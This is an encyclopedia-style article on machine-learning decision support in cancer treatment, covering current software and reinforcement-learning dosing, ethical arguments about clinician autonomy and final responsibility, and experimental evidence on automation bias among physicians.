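# Machine-Learning Decision Support in Oncology: Clinician Autonomy and Final Responsibility for Treatment

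## Treatment decisions in oncology and the software that advises on them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. In oncology, the branch of medicine that treats cancer, older programs applied rules that experts had written. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which developers fit a model to the records, images and outcomes of earlier patients and then apply it to new ones. Depending on the product, the clinician receives a forecast of how the tumour will behave, a comparison of drugs, a dose, or a complete written treatment plan.

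### How a treatment decision comes about

Doctors first have to establish what kind of cancer a patient has and how far it has spread. A pathologist examines a biopsy (a small sample of the tumour) under the microscope, radiologists read the scans, and the team uses these findings to assign a stage, a standardised measure of the cancer's spread. Laboratory tests add molecular results, such as mutations in the tumour's genes. Some of these serve as biomarkers, measured features that indicate a patient's prognosis or likely response to a treatment. In lung cancer, for instance, oncologists look at the level of a protein called PD-L1 when they consider immunotherapy, drugs that turn the immune system against the tumour. According to Družić (2025) in *AI in Oncology Clinical Decision Support*, about 20 to 30% of patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer benefit durably from these drugs,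 and PD-L1 is one of the imperfect markers oncologists use to guess which patients will.

Doctors use a patient's diagnosis, stage and biomarkers to find the relevant part of a clinical guideline, which sets out the treatments that experts recommend for patients of that type. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of leading cancer centres, maintains one widely used set of guidelines. It describes them as based on evidence and driven by expert consensus, and updates them throughout the year (NCCN, 2026). A guideline still leaves much undecided. In *Physician-Complementing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*, Chen and Gale point out that few patients resemble those in the clinical trials behind it. They give the example of a patient who needs immunotherapy but also has an autoimmune disease, for whom doctors have little data.

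In many hospitals the case then goes to a tumour board, a meeting where radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and oncologists review the results and recommend a plan. British hospitals treat the board as the gold standard for planning cancer care. However, *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (University of Oxford, 2025) cites a review by the charity Cancer Research UK which found that teams often have less than two minutes per patient and postpone 7% of cases because information is missing.

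The board's plan is a recommendation, and the treating oncologist still has to discuss it with the patient. Trials usually measure how long patients live, or how long they live without their disease getting worse. Chen and Gale note that many people rank quality of life higher, or would accept a shorter life in exchange for less time in hospital. They also doubt that doctors weigh everything they believe they weigh. In a panel study of breast cancer treatment in which Gale took part, physicians said they needed roughly 15 facts about a patient before recommending a therapy, but an analysis of their choices showed they used three or four at most. That study dates from 2000 and concerned one form of treatment, so it is weak evidence about practice today. Still, it explains why software that can process many variables at once appeals to oncologists.

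### What the software produces

ArteraAI Prostate, the most established product, analyses scanned images of a prostate biopsy and estimates the patient's ten-year risks that the cancer will spread to distant organs and that he will die of it. The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes the software in its authorisation letter as intended to assist physicians with decisions based on prognosis. Imaging Technology News reported the authorisation in August 2025 (*AI-Digital Pathology Software for Prostate Cancer Care*). A related laboratory test from the same company also predicts whether a man will benefit from adding a short course of hormone therapy to radiotherapy. According to Družić, the developers trained and validated the model on data from thousands of patients in large randomised trials, and NCCN cited the test in its prostate cancer guidelines in 2024.

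Doctors in the United States order the test as part of standard care, but it is less clear how much it changes their decisions. In August 2026 Artera, the manufacturer, enrolled the first patient in a registry that will record whether the results change treatment choices and physicians' confidence. Accurate prediction does not by itself show that patients fare better because their doctor saw the prediction, and Artera also distinguishes between validating a test and showing that it is useful.

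Other software sets out treatment options. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, has used a platform called Solavia since 30 June 2026. It shows physicians evidence, biomarkers, guidelines and therapeutic options inside the patient's electronic record, according to *NYU Langone, Dana-Farber co-develop oncology platform* in Becker's Hospital Review. Current examples of software that also ranks the options come from research. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that names a primary recommendation, gives a level of confidence, and compares it with the alternatives in a table. The researchers tested it on simulated patients and on the past records of 587 people with ovarian cancer.

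Software can also plan the treatment itself. In radiotherapy, it can calculate how to aim the beams so that the tumour receives enough radiation and the surrounding organs receive as little as possible. Asharq Al-Awsat, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتخطيط علاج السرطان... من ساعات إلى دقائق*, describes a September 2026 study in which researchers ran an automated planner on the data of 33 lung cancer patients. The planner took about eight minutes per plan, compared with two to three hours for specialists. Three doctors who did not know where each plan came from judged 87.9% of the automated plans acceptable without changes. The average dose to the best-functioning parts of the lung was 15.1% lower than in the manual plans. The study assessed only the plans and did not establish that patients lived longer or had fewer complications.

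CURATE.AI, a system that recommends drug doses, has been used with patients. It fits a simple curve to a patient's earlier doses and biomarker readings and uses the curve to propose the next dose. *AI Digital Twins Personalise Chemo Dosing, Reducing Drug Use by 20%* (EMJ) reports a feasibility trial in ten people with advanced solid tumours. Clinicians accepted 97.2% of the recommended doses, which were about 20% lower on average. The trial shows that doctors will work with such a system, but ten patients are far too few to show that the lower doses control cancer equally well. The trial's clinical lead, Raghav Sundar, speaks only of "important first steps" in NUS Medicine's *Right patient right dose right time*. In May 2025, *AI Platform Could Aid Precision Dosing for Multiple Conditions* (Clinical Research News) described CURATE.AI as still on trial in several studies.

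The newest systems write treatment plans using large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to compose answers in prose. OncoBrain, which Spiess, Zitu and colleagues (2026) evaluated in *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning*, applies such a model to the kind of case summary a tumour board receives, covering first symptoms, diagnostic tests, tissue diagnosis, stage and mutations. The program prompts the doctor for missing details, retrieves passages from guidelines, drug labels and research papers, draws on plans that experts at a leading cancer centre wrote for earlier patients, and drafts a plan with citations. A separate safety layer screens the draft for invented or dangerous content before the doctor sees it.

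Spiess and colleagues tested OncoBrain on written cases that a GPT model drafted and clinicians edited for realism. Three groups of clinicians then completed 173 reviews of OncoBrain's plans. On a scale from 1 to 5, the mean score for agreement with evidence and guidelines was between 4.56 and 4.70 in all three groups. Scores for time saved varied more between groups. The five subspecialist oncologists always gave a 5, while nurse practitioners and other advanced practice providers averaged 3.60. Some reviewers in the wider physician group gave the lowest possible score for safety.

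Clinicians mostly rated the plans as acceptable to read. The study did not compare the plans with any written by doctors, and it did not measure patient outcomes. Four members of the team list the company Oncobrain, Inc. as an affiliation, although the team declares no conflicts of interest.

The study includes one real patient, an 80-year-old man with a skin lymphoma, cirrhosis and a previous liver cancer. OncoBrain summarised response rates, side effects and survival for several drugs, and his doctor went through the figures with him and his family. The patient chose bexarotene and tolerated it well in the first weeks. One case proves little about the software, but it shows that such a plan comes before the conversation with the patient, while the choice is still open.

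TrustedMDT, a system from the University of Oxford, is designed for tumour boards. One component summarises the patient's record, another determines the cancer's stage, and a third drafts recommendations in line with professional guidelines. The university announced a pilot in December 2025 that would first compare the software's output with expert decisions on anonymised cases and then test it in simulated meetings. Language models are already in everyday use for a more limited task. In December 2026 NCCN added a chat function that answers clinicians' questions using only the text of its guidelines.

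A decade ago IBM promoted Watson for Oncology as a program that would use large bodies of data to recommend treatments. Družić recalls that many systems of that generation struggled to win clinicians' trust or improve outcomes, partly because they relied on guidelines and literature without complete information about the individual patient.

### Reinforcement learning and the choice of dose

Most prediction software in this field uses supervised learning, in which developers train a model on many past cases and their outcomes so that it can predict the outcome of a new case. Treatment, however, is a series of decisions, each of which changes the patient's condition before the next. Reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning designed for such a series, trains a program to choose the actions that maximise a numerical reward over time.

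Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, explain the method through the adjustment of a chemotherapy dose. At each visit the program receives a description of the patient, called the state: blood counts, the size of the tumour, side effects so far. It selects an action, such as giving 75% of the standard dose. The patient's condition changes, and the program receives a reward, which is positive if the tumour shrinks and negative if the drug does harm. The rule that links each state to an action is the policy, and learning consists in improving the policy until it earns the highest total reward:

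$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward at the current visit, $r_1$ is the reward at the next visit, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's white blood cell count is already low. A full dose shrinks the tumour well (3 points) but leads to a serious infection by the next visit (minus 5). A reduced dose shrinks it a little at each of the two visits (1 point each). With $\gamma = 0.9$, the full dose scores 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 and the reduced dose scores 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the program learns to reduce the dose even though the full dose scores higher at the first visit. If the designers had set the penalty for infection at 1 point, the full dose would have scored higher overall, 2.1 to 1.9, so the choice of reward is a value judgement.

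No one hands the program these totals in advance. In Q-learning, the variant that most of the early chemotherapy studies used, it keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-term reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward $r$ just received with the best estimate available in the new state $s'$. The number $\alpha$ sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

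The program can only discover a better dose by trying doses, including bad ones. Because an overdose can kill, researchers train the program on simulated patients or on the records of patients whose treatment is already over. Of the 16 studies that Eckardt and colleagues tabulated in 2021, nine used simulated patients or tumours, six used past patient records and one used laboratory cell lines. A simulation is only as good as its model of the tumour, while records can be incomplete, and the benefit or harm of a dose may appear so late that nobody can say which decision caused it.

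Five years later the field has moved closer to real data but has not yet reached patient care. In 2024 a team from Oxford and the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida trained a program to schedule prostate cancer treatment, using virtual patients generated by a mathematical model. The schedules could double the time to relapse, according to the University of Oxford's *Study demonstrates how AI can develop more personalised cancer treatment strategies* (2024). *Enhancing Treatment Decisions for Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* presents a program that recommends drugs for one genetic type of lung cancer, along with a free web version that oncologists may use experimentally. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) starts with a mathematical tumour model, then uses hospital records of colon cancer because such models are not accepted in clinical practice,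 and evaluates the result against criteria developed with an oncologist.

Qin and colleagues' ovarian cancer program is also a reinforcement learner, and it shows how designers try to make learning from records safe. It can recommend only treatments that doctors gave often enough to similar patients. Five separately trained networks score each option, and when the scores differ widely, the program flags the case for a clinician, which happened in 39.9% of the ovarian cases. Its predicted benefit was more than twice that of the best rival method, but Qin and colleagues calculated that benefit in their own simulation of the patients and used another model in place of the clinicians who would review the flagged cases.

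In *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, Yadav and Gupta (2026) still rate reinforcement learning as "less mature" in clinical oncology than the other branches of machine learning. They want reliable simulators, careful methods for evaluating a new policy on old data, and safety-focused clinical validation before it advises on real patients.

### Black boxes

A small Q-learning program can store its estimates in a table, where a doctor with enough patience could look up why it recommends one dose over another. Real patients differ in too many respects for a table, so current systems use a deep neural network instead, which stores what it has learned across a very large number of internal weights. People can inspect these weights, but nobody can find a medical reason in them. Such a system is called a black box because its user cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

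Developers offer partial remedies. Yadav and Gupta describe tools that estimate which features of a case most influenced a prediction, and heat maps that mark the regions of a tissue slide that a model weighted most. OncoBrain displays its sources next to each step of its written reasoning, so a doctor can check whether a guideline contains the recommendation. These aids help catch errors, but the computation inside the language model stays hidden. Eckardt and colleagues think clinicians may not need to understand the exact model if they can follow the causal path it relies on, but they found no satisfactory way to show that path in healthcare. The lack of an explanation matters most when the oncologist and the program disagree about a patient, who has a right to know the grounds for the treatment.

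One objection to such software is that it threatens the clinician's autonomy. Eckardt and colleagues reply that this worry "can be set aside", because doctors will use the software as they now use molecular and genetic data, while final responsibility "undoubtedly lies with the oncologist". The dispute is over whether an oncologist who relies on the software's advice still exercises independent judgement, and whether the oncologist alone should answer for decisions based on wrong advice.

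## What clinician autonomy is and what it is for

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024) defines professional autonomy as the individual doctor's freedom to judge what is medically indicated for a patient and to propose it. The patient decides whether to accept the proposal, so an oncologist does not lose any professional autonomy when a patient refuses the chemotherapy she recommends.

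The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Seoul on Professional Autonomy and Clinical Independence* (2008) similarly defines autonomy as the freedom to exercise professional judgement without "undue or inappropriate influence" from outsiders. Scans, colleagues and guidelines all properly influence a doctor's judgement, so someone who objects to the software has to show that its influence is undue, not just that it has influence.

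### What professional autonomy is not

Doctors also have a collective freedom to set their profession's standards and discipline its members. The WMA once covered both freedoms in one text, the *Declaration of Madrid on Professional Autonomy and Self-Regulation* (1987), but later replaced it with the Seoul declaration on clinical independence and a rewritten *Declaration of Madrid on Professionally-led Regulation* (2009). The distinction is useful because the two freedoms can conflict. When a panel of oncologists writes a strict guideline, the profession is regulating itself, but each oncologist has less room to choose.

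A doctor's personal conscience is a separate matter. She may refuse to take part in a lawful procedure she finds morally unacceptable, such as abortion or euthanasia. The WMA's *International Code of Medical Ethics* (1949), last revised in 2022, permits this only if the refusal does not harm the patient, discriminate against them or endanger their health. The doctor must also tell the patient that they can consult someone else. Funer and Wiesing describe such a refusal as stepping out of the professional relationship, and they expect software not to affect it.

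The patient's autonomy has a different basis from the doctor's. Patients may withdraw consent for any reason, including a bad one, because the life is their own. A doctor needs medical grounds for a recommendation because it concerns someone else's life.

Autonomy also differs from discretion, the freedom to choose without giving a reason. An oncologist who picks one of two equally good anti-nausea drugs because she is used to it is exercising discretion. Funer and Wiesing deny that doctors have any right to recommend something other than what makes medical sense, and the WMA accepts in its Seoul declaration that "professional rules, standards and the evidence base" limit autonomy. Funer and Wiesing also argue that treatment should vary with patients' characteristics, preferences and abilities, but not because one doctor reasoned carelessly or because an insurer pays more for one procedure.

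The WMA's code on independent judgement fits this narrower idea of autonomy. The WMA tells physicians to always exercise independent professional judgement and not to let possible benefits to themselves or their institution influence it. They must take responsibility for their medical decisions and must not change a sound judgement because of "instructions contrary to medical considerations". An oncologist can cite this rule against a manager who wants more patients in a profitable infusion clinic, but not against an instruction based on good medical evidence.

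### The argument that autonomy is a means

Funer and Wiesing begin with the purpose of medicine, which is to promote the patient's health and well-being while respecting the patient's autonomy and rights. General rules cannot fully achieve this, because patients differ in their circumstances and wishes. Doctors must therefore fit the treatment to the person, and they need autonomy to do so. They must be free to depart from a rule that would serve the patient badly, and free from pressures that have nothing to do with medicine. Funer and Wiesing conclude that this autonomy deserves protection only as far as it serves patients better than the alternatives would.

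It is legitimate to limit a doctor's judgement if a standard procedure or a machine serves patients better than that judgement does unaided. Funer and Wiesing hold that if researchers prove that doctors who use a program make a certain kind of decision better for their patients than doctors who do not, a doctor has a duty to consider the program's recommendations, but not a duty to follow them. She can reject a particular recommendation if she has arguments that it is not the best for this patient, and sometimes she has a moral duty to do so.

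This condition is demanding because it requires comparing decisions made with and without the software, judged by patients' health and wishes. An accurate forecast does not satisfy it, and the studies described in the previous section do not provide that comparison. Funer and Wiesing's argument therefore gives oncologists a reason to want better trials, but does not yet oblige them to use any of the software tested in those studies.

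A moral duty to use a proven tool does not mean that an authority should enforce that duty. Similarly, doctors ought to read new trial results, but no regulator checks that they have read each one. In its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025), the WMA supports the use of AI where it demonstrably serves patients, but opposes making its use a condition for a doctor's licence or for payment.

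The argument defends a doctor's freedom to override the software on the assumption that overrides help patients. They often should, because a program that works well on average can fail people who hardly appear in its training data, and a doctor who recognises such a patient helps by disregarding its advice. But doctors can also override out of habit or overconfidence. If studies showed that overrides in some type of decision usually left patients worse off, the same argument would count against the freedom to override there. Funer and Wiesing accept that something else could in principle replace the need for a doctor's autonomy. They defend it because of the software's present limitations, so their defence could stop applying as the software improves.

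### What a doctor needs in order to exercise it

A patient who signs a consent form without understanding it has not really consented. Ethicists therefore require that patients have adequate information, are competent to use it, and decide voluntarily. Funer and Wiesing apply the same three conditions to doctors who work with software.

Doctors need information about the program as a whole and about each recommendation. Before they use a program, someone must have examined the quality of its training data and the evidence that it benefits patients. The doctor then needs enough detail to judge whether a recommendation suits her patient. Funer and Wiesing don't think she has to understand every step of the computation, since medicine has long accepted treatments on the strength of trial results. But an explanation can reveal that the program is unreliable for a group the patient belongs to.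 Funer and Wiesing cite Amann and colleagues, who argue that developers undermine the doctor's ability to catch a model's mistakes if they could explain the model but don't.

Competence is the ability to use this information. Funer and Wiesing draw on a list by Sand and colleagues, which includes knowing a program's error rates, understanding how image quality affects the result, and knowing which task the program was built for. An oncologist also has to explain the advice to the patient. This becomes difficult when the software recommends one drug and the guideline another, and she cannot tell why. She may then have no better option than to tell the patient about both and let them choose which kind of evidence to trust, without the professional judgement they came for.

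A doctor's decision is voluntary if she can depart from the software's advice when she has good grounds. A hospital that, for non-medical reasons, ordered its staff to follow the advice would violate this condition. Funer and Wiesing knew of nobody who had proposed such an order, and worried more about pressures that have the same effect, such as shortages of staff and time, payment schemes that discourage checking, and fear of legal consequences. A tumour board that has two minutes to discuss a finished draft plan is formally free to reject it, but has little time to find out whether it should.

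On this account, a doctor can lose autonomy even if nobody has forbidden her anything. Software could therefore affect her autonomy even though she makes the final decision.

### Whether judgement has a worth of its own

Some writers value a doctor's judgement for more than its results. In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025) ask what makes a doctor an epistemic authority, someone whose superior knowledge gives others reason to accept what she tells them. They agree with the philosopher Popowicz that this authority comes from the method a doctor has mastered. A doctor knows how medicine investigates a question, so she can help a patient see what counts as a good reason for a treatment. Machine learning finds correlations in data, whereas medicine also looks for causes. Kerasidou and Kerasidou conclude that software should remain one of the doctor's tools, however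 accurate it is.

The philosopher London objects that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing why it works, so it seems inconsistent to demand more of software. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine at least tries to close such gaps, for example through randomised trials. But this example supports London more than it supports them, because a randomised trial can show that a drug causes patients to improve without showing how. Researchers could test a program in the same way, by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without it. If patients did better with the program, that result would give doctors a good reason, by medicine's own standards, to consult it. A bare recommendation would still give the patient no reasons, and that part of the argument stands. Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues (2025), in *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision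 making in medicine*, make a related point about second opinions. Two doctors who disagree can exchange arguments, but a doctor cannot do this with the software.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) defend clinical judgement on moral grounds. They build on the work of Pellegrino and Thomasma, who held that medicine rests on doctors' public promise to use their knowledge for the good of the sick. A doctor has to work out what could be wrong with a patient, what could be done, and what should be done. Software increasingly helps identify the options, but deciding what should be done requires someone to weigh the evidence together with the patient's values, respond to the patient's suffering and take responsibility for the choice. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that software can do none of this because it is not a moral agent, and that larger datasets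 would not change that.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues nevertheless concede that a doctor who declines a tool proven to reduce errors, without justification, fails in her professional responsibility. In practice, then, they agree with Funer and Wiesing. They disagree only about a more extreme case, a hypothetical clinic where the doctors pass on whatever a program recommends, and where patients live longer and get treatment that matches their wishes more closely than anywhere else. Omeljančiuk and colleagues think something important is still missing there, because nobody has judged what should be done for each patient.

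A defender of the instrumental view can reply that if patients want a person to think about their case and answer for it, that wish counts like any other, and a clinic that ignores it serves them less well than the example supposes. If patients have no such wish, the loss falls mainly on the doctors, whose professional integrity is a poor reason to give a patient worse treatment. This reply seems right about the choice of treatment but is less convincing about responsibility, because a patient may need someone to answer for a mistake even if they never thought to ask for it beforehand.

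Medical organisations most often justify clinician autonomy by appealing to trust. CPME, which represents European doctors, says in its *Statement on the independence of the medical profession* (2024) that trust "can only exist if the doctor's autonomy is real". A doctors' organisation has an interest in saying so, but there is also some evidence from patients. In the focus groups of *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, many participants wanted the physician to assess the images independently, not just check that the AI's result was plausible. They believed that only a physician could see the patient as a whole.

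Software doesn't necessarily weaken that trust. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* examined people who had consulted AI themselves. Those who thought it agreed with their physician and helped them understand the physician's reasoning tended to report more trust in physicians. This finding is a correlation and concerns patients' own use of AI, so it doesn't show what happens when the doctor uses it. But many of these patients treated the agreement as independent confirmation, which a doctor who merely repeats a program's output cannot provide. Trust is therefore a good reason to protect doctors' independent judgement, but this reason rests on what patients need, so the instrumental view already includes it.

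### Three cases

Doctors had a similar argument about guidelines. Evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials above a doctor's intuition, spread in the 1990s. Critics complained that it would lead to "cookbook medicine", with doctors following recipes regardless of the patient. According to Funer and Wiesing, its defenders replied that the doctor's central task was to combine knowledge of the individual case with the best evidence from studies. Guidelines later became the normal starting point for treatment decisions in oncology.

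In a council resolution, the WMA (2013) objected to European bodies without medical expertise writing standards, but it did not oppose guidelines themselves and asked for standards based on solid medical evidence. In *Physicians urged to participate in health systems change to safeguard professional autonomy*, its president for 2024–2025, Ashok Philip, likewise insisted that physicians must draw up the guidelines. On the instrumental view, evidence justifies a guideline, and who wrote it matters only because doctors are likely to write better ones. The same would hold for software that a company has developed.

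Suppose an oncologist has prescribed the same chemotherapy combination for twenty years, and a new guideline rules it out because trials have shown that patients live longer on another combination with no more side effects. If she preferred the old regimen out of habit, she loses only discretion. If she sincerely believes it works better, the guideline does limit her autonomy, but the limit is justified because large trials are a better guide than her memory of her own patients. However, if a patient has heart disease that makes the new drugs dangerous, and would never have qualified for the trials, a guideline without exceptions would wrongly prevent the oncologist from using her judgement where the patient most needs it. The complaint about cookbook medicine is justified when it is made against guidelines that allow no such exceptions.

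People differ on what counts as a gain or loss of autonomy. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, a review of earlier research, found four studies in which AI seemed likely to enhance autonomy, in part because it could help doctors follow guidelines. The reviewers point out that strict adherence may instead reduce a doctor's control over treatment. Both can be true, since a doctor may have fewer options but be better able to choose a good one.

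In another case, a program estimates from a biopsy that a man's prostate cancer is unlikely to spread. The oncologist reads the score but recommends more intensive treatment, because a later scan, which the program did not use, shows an enlarged lymph node. She loses no autonomy, because she has considered the evidence and given a reason that concerns this patient, as Funer and Wiesing require. They warn, however, that people who disagree with an algorithm often have to produce far more and better evidence than went into its recommendation. Some extra burden is reasonable when the program has a good record, but it becomes wrong when colleagues would dismiss the scan simply because the score came from a computer.

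Finally, a hospital might require doctors to justify every override in writing. This rule does not in itself take away an oncologist's autonomy, because she may still decide as she thinks best. The duty to give reasons is also hardly new. The WMA's code already requires accurate medical records, and its statement on AI calls for ways to compare the software's recommendations with doctors' final decisions. Such records could show where the software fails, which would help later patients.

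Requiring a clinician to write a reason only when she disagrees with the software could limit her autonomy in practice. At the end of a crowded clinic, accepting the recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it takes five minutes. If managers also count overrides against her, she has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the patient. Her choice is then no longer fully voluntary in Funer and Wiesing's sense, and this loss of autonomy is wrong because patients gain nothing from it. The WMA opposes using data about clinicians to penalise them. The hospital could ask for one line of reasoning whether she accepts or rejects the advice, which would remove the incentive to agree but add paperwork.

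## How decision support could erode autonomy

The autonomy objection is that clinicians who use decision-support software decide in name only, because its advice changes their decisions, often bypassing their own assessment of the patient. On this view, the clinician signs the order, but the choice of treatment comes from the program.

The influence described in the first premise does little harm to autonomy by itself, because scans and colleagues properly influence doctors too. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that doctors often accept the advice unexamined, and especially on the word "often". If they do so in one decision out of a hundred, the conclusion is true of that decision but not of their practice as a whole.

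An oncologist's own assessment could stop influencing treatment decisions in several ways. She may defer to the software on cases she could have judged herself. She may lose the skill to judge cases because she no longer practices it. Or colleagues, managers and lawyers may put her under so much pressure to agree with the software that she stops disagreeing. These roughly threaten the information, competence and voluntariness that Funer and Wiesing require for autonomy.

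### Disagreement with an opaque adviser

Suppose an oncologist favours surgery for a patient and the software recommends chemotherapy. Grote and Berens (2020), quoted in *The Deception of Certainty*, compare this to a disagreement between two equally competent peers and ask how much weight the clinician should give to the algorithm's recommendation.

The oncologist cannot argue the matter with the software as she would with a colleague, so she has to rely on the program's track record, her own, and what she knows about the patient.

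An invented example shows how far track records can take her. Suppose each patient has two treatment options, one of which is right. The software picks the right one for 80% of patients and the oncologist for 70%. Their errors are independent, meaning that a case that misleads the oncologist is no more likely than any other to mislead the software. For every 100 patients, the results are:

| | Oncologist right | Oncologist wrong |
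|---|---|---|
| Software right | 56 | 24 |
| Software wrong | 14 | 6 |

The oncologist and the software disagree about 38 patients (24 + 14), and the software is right about 24 of them, or 63%. An oncologist who always deferred to the software would choose correctly for 80 patients instead of 70, so deferring is better on average.

She can do better still if she knows something the software doesn't. Suppose she keeps her own choice in 10 of the 38 disagreements because of facts the software never received, such as a new scan, and is right in seven of the ten. She then chooses correctly for 84 patients. If she had picked the ten disagreements at random, she would have been right for only about 77. An override helps only if she is more likely than the software to be right about that particular patient. This may be true for types of patients who were rare in the training data, since the software's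 80% accuracy is an average.

In practice, the oncologist's errors and the software's are unlikely to be independent. Webb, Thavanesan and colleagues, in *Health care professionals' perceptions of machine learning based clinical decision support systems*, describe a program for oesophageal cancer that learned from the treatment decisions doctors at one English hospital had made for 893 patients. Such a program may repeat the doctors' mistakes. Suppose the software is still right 80% of the time and the oncologist 70%, but they disagree about only 20 of 100 patients. The software must then be right about 15 of those 20, which strengthens the case for deferring to it when they disagree. But their agreement becomes less reassuring, because both are now wrong about 15 patients instead of 6.

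Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go. Kerasidou and Kerasidou describe Zagzebski's view that accepting someone as an authority means replacing one's own belief with theirs and dismissing any contrary belief. Critics such as Lackey and Hauswald argue that this is never justified. The example supports a more modest rule of following the better adviser unless one has a specific reason not to.

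An oncologist who follows this rule still exercises her own judgement. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* cites a definition of authorities as those we "conscientiously judge" to perform better than we do in a given domain. An oncologist who has checked how well the software does for patients like hers has made that kind of judgement. Supporting the objection therefore requires evidence that doctors defer without checking.

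### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to cancer treatment. The participants were 32 physicians at two academic institutions, half of them residents in internal medicine and half working in haematology and oncology. Each considered 12 versions of a case involving a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells, and chose between two treatments labelled only "red" and "blue". The versions differed in the man's general fitness, kidney disease, lung disease and genetic risk.

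The physicians first saw the results of a simulated randomised trial in which patients on the red treatment always went longer without their disease getting worse, and side effects were similar for both treatments. After choosing a treatment, the physicians saw a simulated model's predictions for their patient and chose again. Then they read how the model had performed in outside tests and whether its training data included similar patients, and chose a third time. This order let the researchers see whether physicians followed the model before they had any reason to trust it.

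When the trial and the model agreed and both applied to the patient, all 32 physicians chose the red treatment. When the model instead predicted no survival benefit from red, 21 (66%) switched to blue. When it also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 (88%) switched. They did so before they knew anything about the model's training or accuracy.

The most worrying result came from a version of the patient who was too frail for the trial and had kidney disease, which the model's training data did not cover. Twenty-three physicians (72%) switched to blue when they saw the prediction. When they then read that the model had not learned from patients like him, their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. One physician interviewed afterwards had taken the warning as a disclaimer and "not a big deal since it had good performance".

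Hussain and colleagues consider the early switching consistent with automation bias. The experiment clearly supports the objection's first premise, since the predictions changed what physicians chose. It supports the second premise less strongly, because the researchers invented all the data, so no choice was right or wrong, and a doctor may sensibly prefer a forecast for her own patient to an average from a trial. The frail patient did not fit the trial either, so staying with blue was not an obvious mistake. For another patient whom the training data did not cover, nine physicians did change their choice after reading the warning.

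The set-up may also have encouraged switching. The screen labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which made the predictions look more relevant, and physicians could not postpone the decision or order another test. Only 11.3% of invited doctors took part. About 91% of the participants were still in training and all were under 40, so experienced oncologists might behave differently.

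For three of the patients, the physicians also learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's results in a separate group of people. Their confidence rose after a success and fell after a failure, though the change was statistically clear for only one patient. This response seems sensible, but 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly explain the test, so they knew that a good result should reassure them without understanding what it was evidence of.

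Testing whether doctors accept advice they should reject requires cases with known answers, and most of these come from diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such experiments. In one, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of products in clinical use. The experiment therefore shows that even experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it misleads them at work.

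Language models may make the problem worse, because they present their advice in fluent and confident prose. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model whenever they wanted. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions. The other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six cases, and reasoned less accurately. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which did not prevent the effect. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the course reduced it.

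*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their accuracy and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without it. The article also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. This matters in oncology because a doctor can check a mark on a scan by looking again, but to check a treatment plan she has to repeat much of the reasoning behind it. Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why software has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested this explanation.

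Other trials suggest that doctors sometimes defer too little. Goh and colleagues, whose results Sánchez also reports, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access would probably have scored higher if they had adopted more of its answers. The trial did not measure why they failed to benefit, and poor prompting is as plausible an explanation as unwillingness to accept the model's answers.

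A 2026 trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, examined whether physicians in real clinics deferred to a chatbot. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They take this as strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway, and this analysis does not show what happens when the advice is wrong.

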